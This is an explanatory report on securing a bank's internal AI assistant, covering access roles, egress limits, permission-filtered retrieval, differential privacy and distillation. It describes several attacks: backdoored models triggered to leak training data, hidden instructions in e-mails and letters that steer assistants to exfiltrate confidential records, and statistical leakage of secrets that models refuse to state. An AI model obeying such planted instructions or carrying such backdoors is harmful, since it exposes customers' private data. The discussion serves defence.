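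Zhang and Pei also examined whether the attacker's server could reply with text that encouraged the user to reveal more. They tested two filters that look for malicious instructions in retrieved text. Blunt requests for personal details got through both the search ranking and the filter 27% or 40% of the time, depending on the filter. Subtler hints got through 81% or 87% of the time. Even a perfect filter of this kind would not have prevented the original theft, because it doesn't check outgoing data.

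The researchers estimate that an attacker could collect about 7.8 of ten personal details in five turns if the user cooperated, but only about 0.8 if the user usually stopped answering or changed the subject. These figures are rough at best, because with the 87% success rate above, the paper's formula gives only about six details for the cooperative user.

The 94% figure applies only to a model that has this backdoor and can contact outside servers freely. Zhang and Pei used invented users and an isolated test environment, so they did not measure how often a real company's network controls would stop the data. They acknowledge that strict limits on outgoing connections reduce the danger. These limits also help against ordinary malware such as the LiteLLM code, which sent out stolen passwords without involving a model.

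An attacker could combine these routes. A customer's letter might contain the secret instruction that makes a backdoored base model repeat its training data, and an e-mail or web tool could then send the text out of the bank. The model's publisher would no longer need direct access to the assistant. This would be much slower than the attack Zhang, Sun and their colleagues tested, because they collected thousands of answers and a letter might produce only one or two. Even so, the bank shouldn't assume that outsiders can't reach an internal model that reads their messages.

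### Copying a model through its answers

Somebody can also take a model's abilities without obtaining its weights or its training data. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The developer collects prompts x₁ to xₙ, records the teacher's answers y₁ to yₙ, and adjusts the student's weights θ to minimise:

L(θ) = −Σ (from i = 1 to n) log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

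Here p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's answer. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did. This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that another model generated the examples. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) calls it a standard training technique. It becomes contentious when the teacher belongs to a competitor that forbids it.

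On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to the agencies, the companies hid their identities by sending requests through resellers and cloud providers, and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

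They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained this way. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, notes that the figure had persuaded investors that a leading model could be cheap to build.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But that list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download. These problems don't disprove the main accusation, which Anthropic and OpenAI have also made, but they are a reason to be careful with the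 details. Outsiders can't easily check the totals either, because the American companies hold the account records.

*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US government acted on them. The ministry also defended distillation as a common practice that American companies use too. The US agencies agree that distillation can be legitimate, so this defence doesn't address their more specific charge that the companies evaded access restrictions.

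NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies take three steps:

1. Look for suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately reaches its maximum usage.
2. Subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers so that the copied data is less useful.
3. Share information with cloud providers and resellers, since a campaign may spread its requests among many of them.

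The second step could harm honest customers. Suppose the bank bought access to an American model and moved all its staff onto a new account in one day. The sudden heavy use might resemble a distillation campaign, and the provider might start giving the bank slightly worse answers without telling it. The bank's earlier validation would no longer apply to the model its staff were using. A bank in this position should ask the provider whether it alters answers like this, and regularly repeat a fixed set of test questions.

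Distillation is a smaller concern for the bank's internal assistant, because foreign competitors can't query it and would gain little from its skill at drafting letters about overdrafts. An employee could still copy the assistant by saving its answers. The contractor trained it for this work with 20,000 examples, so a similar number of saved answers might train another model to do much the same. Losing the answers would be worse than losing the skills, because the answers could contain the details of thousands of customers. An employee asking 200 questions a day would need 100 working days to collect 20,000 answers, while a program that received one every five seconds would need about 28 hours.

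## Restricting access to internal models

The bank could stop a program from collecting 20,000 answers by limiting how many questions one account may ask in a day. That limit would not stop an administrator from copying the model file, or an engineer from connecting the assistant to the payroll system. Different people need to query the model, copy it or connect it to other systems for their work, so the bank should control each of these separately.

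### Four permissions

Companies usually manage access by role. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) explains that each role carries certain permissions, and that people should have only those their work requires. For an internal model, the bank has four permissions to give out:

- to query the model, by asking questions and reading the answers
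- to change it, by replacing its weights or editing its chat template, standing instructions or server settings
- to copy its weights
- to decide which data and tools it can reach

An employee who is allowed to query the assistant does not need its weights. With a copy, the employee could run the model at home, where the bank keeps no log, and spend months trying to extract letters the model memorised. An administrator who makes backups has to copy the weights but has no reason to ask the assistant about customers.

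Letting one person both change a model and decide what it can access is especially risky. An engineer with both permissions could plant a backdoor that steals records and give the model the e-mail tool it needs to send them out. *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3*, from the SANS Institute (Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), gives a related example in which one AI agent checks another's answers. Anyone who can tamper with the checker's model or prompt can let bad answers through.

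Ordinary computer systems tend to combine these permissions. Anyone who can read a file can copy it, and the serving software has to read the weights to run the model. The bank should therefore run that software under its own account, which no person can log in to. The servers' signature check already stops administrators from swapping the file.

### RAND's security levels

How strictly to guard each permission depends on who might attack. In 2024 RAND published five security levels for model weights, each designed to stop a certain class of attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions, which describe the attackers roughly as follows.

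| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access | Ten people for several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups on standard operations | 100 people for a year | $10 million |
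| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people for years | $1 billion |

The 2026 report extends the levels to algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It lists 44 ways to steal them, including exposed passwords, bribery and armed break-ins. Six are new, such as reading a screen over somebody's shoulder, and the rest come from the 2024 report. Insights are harder to protect than weights because they exist in many places and a person can repeat some of them in a sentence. Customer records have the same weakness, so the bank may find the 2026 report more useful than the 2024 one.

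Each level adds to the one below. At level 2, an organisation assigns permissions by role. At level 3, administrators receive special rights only when they need them, and nobody may use removable drives. At level 4, the most sensitive material requires two people to be involved.

These levels rest on expert judgement. Twenty specialists took part in the 2026 study, half at a workshop in San Francisco and half remotely. They judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well defences would work, but nobody measured how many thefts each level prevents. They largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. At higher levels, some cybersecurity specialists doubted that soundproofed or shielded rooms were worth the cost, while most of those with an intelligence background thought them essential against hostile states.

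Level 3 is a sensible target for the bank's records because it covers criminal groups and dishonest staff. The weights may need less protection if the adapter contains no real customers' data, since anybody can download the base model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also accept that an organisation may choose different levels for different assets.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* offers a checklist for deployed models. The short version has six controls for model weights, covering encryption, restricted access and storage on secure servers. The full list has 19, including a central inventory, separate networks and regular checks of hashes and signatures.

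RAND's controls reduce risk, as the short version of its list says, but in the full list RAND often overstates this by writing that a control "prevents" theft or "ensures" protection. For example, encrypting stored weights makes a stolen disk useless, but the server normally has to decrypt them to run the model, so an attacker who controls the server may still get them. RAND also lists backups as a defence against theft. They help the bank recover, but each one is another copy to steal, and the 44 attack methods include finding less secure copies.

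### Two-person approval

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they use this control for their own weights. In June 2024 OpenAI said that access to storage holding sensitive research weights required approval from more than one person, and that its research systems could connect only to approved internet addresses. In May 2025 Anthropic said that it required two people to authorise access to weights and had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold them, but it did not publish the limit.

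If one administrator in 200 would take a bribe, both members of a random pair would take one in only about one case in 40,000. Requiring a second person's approval protects less than this suggests if that person approves requests without reading them, or if one phishing e-mail can compromise both accounts. The approver should therefore work in a different team and see exactly what will change.

The bank should require two people to approve any request to change the model, copy its weights or extend its reach. There might be ten such requests a month. Requiring approval for every question would be impractical, because reviewing 2,000 questions a day at a minute each would take more than 33 hours of staff time daily.

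### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a system in a given time. It protects weights because they are large. The table shows how long different thefts would take if the bank let 100 megabytes a day leave the servers that hold its models and records.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each | 140 GB | 1,400 days |
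| The same model at four bits | 35 GB | 350 days |
| The bank's assistant | 5 GB | 50 days |
| An adapter | 100 MB | 1 day |
| A table of customers | 5 MB | 72 minutes |

Under the limit, a large model would take months to steal, which gives the bank time to notice, but the customer records are small enough to be stolen quickly. A five-megabyte table can hold about 83 bytes for each of the 60,000 customers, enough for a name, an account number and a balance.

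Even the 72-minute figure depends on the bank limiting the speed of the connection, in this case to about 1.2 kilobytes a second. If the bank sets only a daily quota, a thief could send the whole table in a second. The limit also has to cover all the servers together. If ten servers each had their own allowance of 100 megabytes a day, a thief could take the 140-gigabyte model in 140 days.

The bank could set a limit lower than 100 megabytes. A 500-word answer takes up about three kilobytes, so 2,000 answers a day come to only six megabytes. At ten megabytes a day, stealing the assistant would take 500 days and stealing the customer table would take 12 hours. One customer's details would still get out in under a second, so to protect records, the bank has to control which ones the assistant can read. The 100-megabyte limit also wouldn't stop distillation, because 20,000 saved answers would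 take up only about 60 megabytes.

### Filtering documents before the model reads them

Abugharbia and colleagues recommend putting the permission check in the search system that supplies the model's documents. They advise against having the model decide what each user may see, because users can often write prompts that get it to reveal restricted information. When an employee asks about a customer, the search system should take the employee's identity from the login, look up which files that person may open, and search only those, so that the model never receives a file the employee isn't allowed to see and can't quote from it.

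*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to do this:

- Metadata filtering attaches permissions to every stored passage and checks them during the search. It works well if the labels are right, but a change of policy may require the bank to relabel a huge number of passages.
- Namespace separation keeps groups of documents in separate stores. It suits the most sensitive material, though the bank may have to keep duplicates of files that several groups need.
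- Post-retrieval filtering searches everything, then removes forbidden passages before the model sees them. It is easy to build but insufficient alone, because one failure of the filter exposes the passage.

The bank could filter ordinary customer files by metadata, filter the results again after retrieval as a second check, and keep fraud investigation files in a separate store.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on such systems, cites an experiment in which permission checks inside the database cut data leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. If both figures come from 1,000 queries, the difference is two leaks versus none, which could easily be due to chance. The design is a better reason for trust, because a database that correctly applies the right rule never releases the forbidden record. The survey adds that leaks return when permission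 labels are faulty or when software has to infer permissions from ordinary language.

The check may also need to cover people other than the employee. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) describe a case in which Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob's e-mail. Bob has hidden instructions in the e-mail that make the assistant encode confidential information in the reply, which Alice may approve because it looks harmless. The researchers therefore want the assistant to use only documents that both Alice and Bob are allowed to see.

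Under this rule, the bank's assistant could use a customer's own statements when drafting a letter to that customer, but not another customer's file or the bank's private notes on credit risk. This might make the letters less helpful. The assistant could still use the private notes in a summary for the employee, as long as the bank started a new session, without the notes, for the letter.

### Separate adapters for separate groups

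A permission check at search time cannot protect information that the model learned in training. Bhatt and colleagues propose that a person may use a fine-tune only if they have permission to read every document used to train it. They reject output filters as a substitute because a filter cannot detect whether an answer draws on a training document that the user is not allowed to read.

The rule forces a choice between training on more documents and serving more people. Suppose 40 employees may read all of a set of 6,000 files, while only 25 of them may read all of a larger set of 10,000. The method looks for the combination with the most permitted pairs of people and documents. It would select the second option, which has 250,000 pairs to the first's 240,000, although the bank might prefer to serve the other 15 employees. Finding the best combination can take too long in a large company,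 so the method uses a shortcut that tries each existing access list as a starting point. Microsoft offers a version of this method in Copilot Tuning.

The bank could also train a separate adapter on each restricted set of documents. *AC-LoRA* (Lazier and colleagues, 2025) selects adapters that match both the question and the user's permissions, then combines the answers if more than one applies. With ten sets of documents, the bank would need ten adapters, rather than the 1,023 needed to cover every possible combination. On two datasets, the system did as well as or better than other ways of mixing adapters. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) instead trains some adapters on the original data and others on masked or deliberately blurred data, and decides which to load for each request.

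All these designs need testing, because a programming error could load the wrong adapter. *Permissioned LLMs* (2025) proposes two measures of whether permissions make the intended difference. One uses attacks meant to detect whether a text was in the training data, and the other uses the usefulness of the model's answers. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues tried both measures on five public datasets.

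Adapters are also slow to adjust when permissions change. If the bank restricts one training document, everyone who loses access to the document must also lose the adapter until the bank retrains the adapter. In a search system, the bank can update the document's permissions and the change applies to the next question. The adapters have to stay separate from the base model, since merging them would give every user the same combined weights.

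### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, give the standard definition. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible results, a training method M must satisfy:

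Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If δ is zero, an ε of 0.1 means that adding one customer's letter can make any result at most 1.1 times as likely. That limit rises to 148 times at an ε of 5 and almost 3,000 times at an ε of 8.

The usual training method calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change larger than a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. If gᵢ is the change suggested by example i, C the maximum size and B the number of examples in the batch, the update follows:

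(1/B) × [Σᵢ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

The shrinking stops one unusual letter from having a large effect, and the noise hides what effect remains.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how well this works. They hid 800 e-mail addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four small models, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before each secret and checked whether it produced the secret. They trained each model three times with each training method, for a total of 2,400 attempts per model and method. The private method used an ε of 5.

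| Model | Secrets recovered, ordinary training | Secrets recovered, private training | Accuracy on sentence pairs, ordinary | Accuracy on sentence pairs, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 0% | 79% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 46% | 0% | 87% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 0% | 75% | 58% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 5% | 0% | 54% | 32% |

In the accuracy test, the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time, so private training left VaultGemma with no useful ability at this task.

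After ordinary training, Llama leaked 16% of secrets that appeared five times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times, so a bank that can't avoid training on real letters should at least remove duplicates. Shrinking the changes without adding noise preserved accuracy but wasn't a reliable defence. Llama still leaked every secret that appeared 50 times, and Gemma 3 leaked 83% of them, compared with 62% after ordinary training.

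The result of zero in 9,600 private attempts is better than the formal guarantee, which covers only one example at a time. If a customer appears in two examples, the limit rises from 148 times to about 22,000, and with 50 examples the limit is meaningless. This is one reason Bhatt and colleagues consider differential privacy unsuitable for restricting access to whole groups of documents. Noor and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might recover something.

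Marek and colleagues show that the same ε can give different protection in practice. They tested whether an attacker could tell if a text was in the fine-tuning data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is certainty. With LoRA and an ε of 8, their strongest attack averaged 0.71 when the data resembled the base model's original training text and 0.64 when it didn't. The pattern reversed when they trained only the model's last layer, so the bank would have to test its own combination of data and method.

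Private training can also make a model state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained a six-billion-weight model on Wikipedia articles, then asked it to write articles on the same topics. On AI topics, an automated check found support for 37.7% of its claims after ordinary training and 31.6% after private training with an ε of 8. The base model, which had not been trained on those articles, scored 32.9%, so private training apparently taught the model nothing useful about them. Human reviewers also found more unsupported claims in articles from a model trained with weaker privacy protection than in those from the ordinarily trained model.

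Other estimates of how much private training hurts performance vary widely. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), it lowered the accuracy of GPT-2, an older model, by 7% to 33% on four sets of medical questions. In *LLM-CEG* (2026), privately trained models predicted general text better than a normally trained one. But the normal model had learned its narrow medical data too closely, and none of the 50 test sentences was medical, so this doesn't show that private training would improve a medical assistant.

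The bank's assistant must state facts about customers correctly, so these losses matter. Training on invented customers and looking up real records through a filtered search avoids most of them. Differential privacy makes more sense if the bank has to train on real letters and can confirm the finished model is still accurate enough.

### Short-lived credentials for tools

The assistant needs a credential to open customer files. If it has a permanent one for the whole database, anybody who steals it or tricks the assistant can reach all 60,000 customers. Attackers exploited this kind of long-lived credential in the LiteLLM case. The bank could issue a much narrower one for each request:

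1. An employee logs in and selects a customer.
2. A separate program checks that the employee may open that customer's file.
3. It issues a credential that can only read that file and expires after ten minutes.
4. The serving software attaches the credential to the search. The model never sees it, so it can't repeat it in an answer.
5. The database checks the credential and records who used it.

A model following a hidden instruction in a customer's letter could then access only the file the employee had already selected. The employee would have to confirm any request to open another.

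Abugharbia and colleagues also recommend giving an agent as few tools as possible and defining exactly what each may do. A tool that saves a draft letter is safer than a general e-mail tool with an instruction not to send. In October, US agencies similarly advised developers to use outside monitoring in test environments to keep models from using tools or privileges they shouldn't have, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

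### Why telling a model to keep a secret is not enough

An access control keeps information away from the model, whereas an instruction only makes some answers less likely. Giving the model every file and telling it which ones to keep from each employee would be easier, but Abugharbia and colleagues call such standing instructions an incomplete and temporary measure.

A model may leak a secret even when it refuses to state it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, told them not to hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared, but a model shown two stories could pick the one written with a given secret up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. One model whose secret was "lighthouse" wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Telling models to avoid anything related to the word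 often made them write so conspicuously about something else that the avoidance became a clue. Short jokes leaked nothing, apparently because the models told much the same jokes whatever the secret was.

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that models can leak a secret number even when they refuse to reveal it. They gave eight commercial models a number to protect, and the models refused all 160 direct requests for it. The researchers then trained a program to find statistical traces of the number in answers to ordinary, unrelated requests. In its most successful case, the program recovered a four-digit number exactly 82% of the time, compared with 0.01% by guessing. A more detailed confidentiality policy could increase the leakage. With one model, the program got 5% of individual digits right after a brief instruction and 64%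 after a long one.

This attack requires knowing which model the organisation uses and how long the number is, and collecting many answers to train the program. Two of the eight models leaked nothing measurable about numbers of four or more digits. A bank employee is unlikely to go to this trouble, but a criminal who wanted a valuable account number might. The attack can't recover a number that isn't in the text the model reads.

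### When restrictions cost too much

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect RAND's levels 1 and 2 to cause little disruption, level 3 to slow work noticeably, and levels 4 and 5 to change how an organisation operates. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that protecting search systems commonly makes their results less useful, slower or less accurate.

Wrong refusals would probably waste more of the bank staff's time than delays. If a permission check adds half a second to each of 2,000 daily questions, staff lose about 17 minutes a day. If it wrongly blocks 5% of the questions and each blocked question takes ten minutes to answer by hand, they lose almost 17 hours a day.

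Refusals may also drive employees to public chatbots. Abugharbia and colleagues argue that a ban on AI is unrealistic because staff can easily get round it. The bank should block public chatbots on machines that can open customer files, but it also needs an approved assistant that people want to use. When the assistant refuses a legitimate request, an employee should be able to get temporary access within an hour or so. The bank should count these requests, because many approvals would suggest its normal permissions are too narrow.

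### Access to the bank's assistant

The table gives each role the least access it needs. The test copy contains only invented customers.

| Who | Query | Change | Copy weights | Decide data and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who look after business customers | Yes, about their own customers | No | No | No |
| Engineers | Test copy only | May propose changes | No | May propose changes |
| Independent validators | Test copy only | No | No | No |
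| Head of model risk | Test copy only | Approves changes, with the head of security | No | No |
| Server administrators | No | May install versions the bank has signed | For backups, if the head of security approves | No |
| Owner of the customer records | No | No | No | Approves changes, with the head of security |
| Contractor | No | May deliver an adapter for review | Keeps only its own adapter | No |
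| The serving software's account | Passes on users' questions | No | Reads the weights to run the model, but cannot export them | No; opens one selected file at a time and saves drafts |

The bank should test every "no" in the table by trying to get around it. For example, it could create a customer file with a distinctive phone number, have an employee who isn't allowed to see the file ask the assistant about that customer in many different ways, and search the answers and logs for the number. It should repeat these tests after any change to the search system. It should also remove people's old permissions on the day they change jobs.
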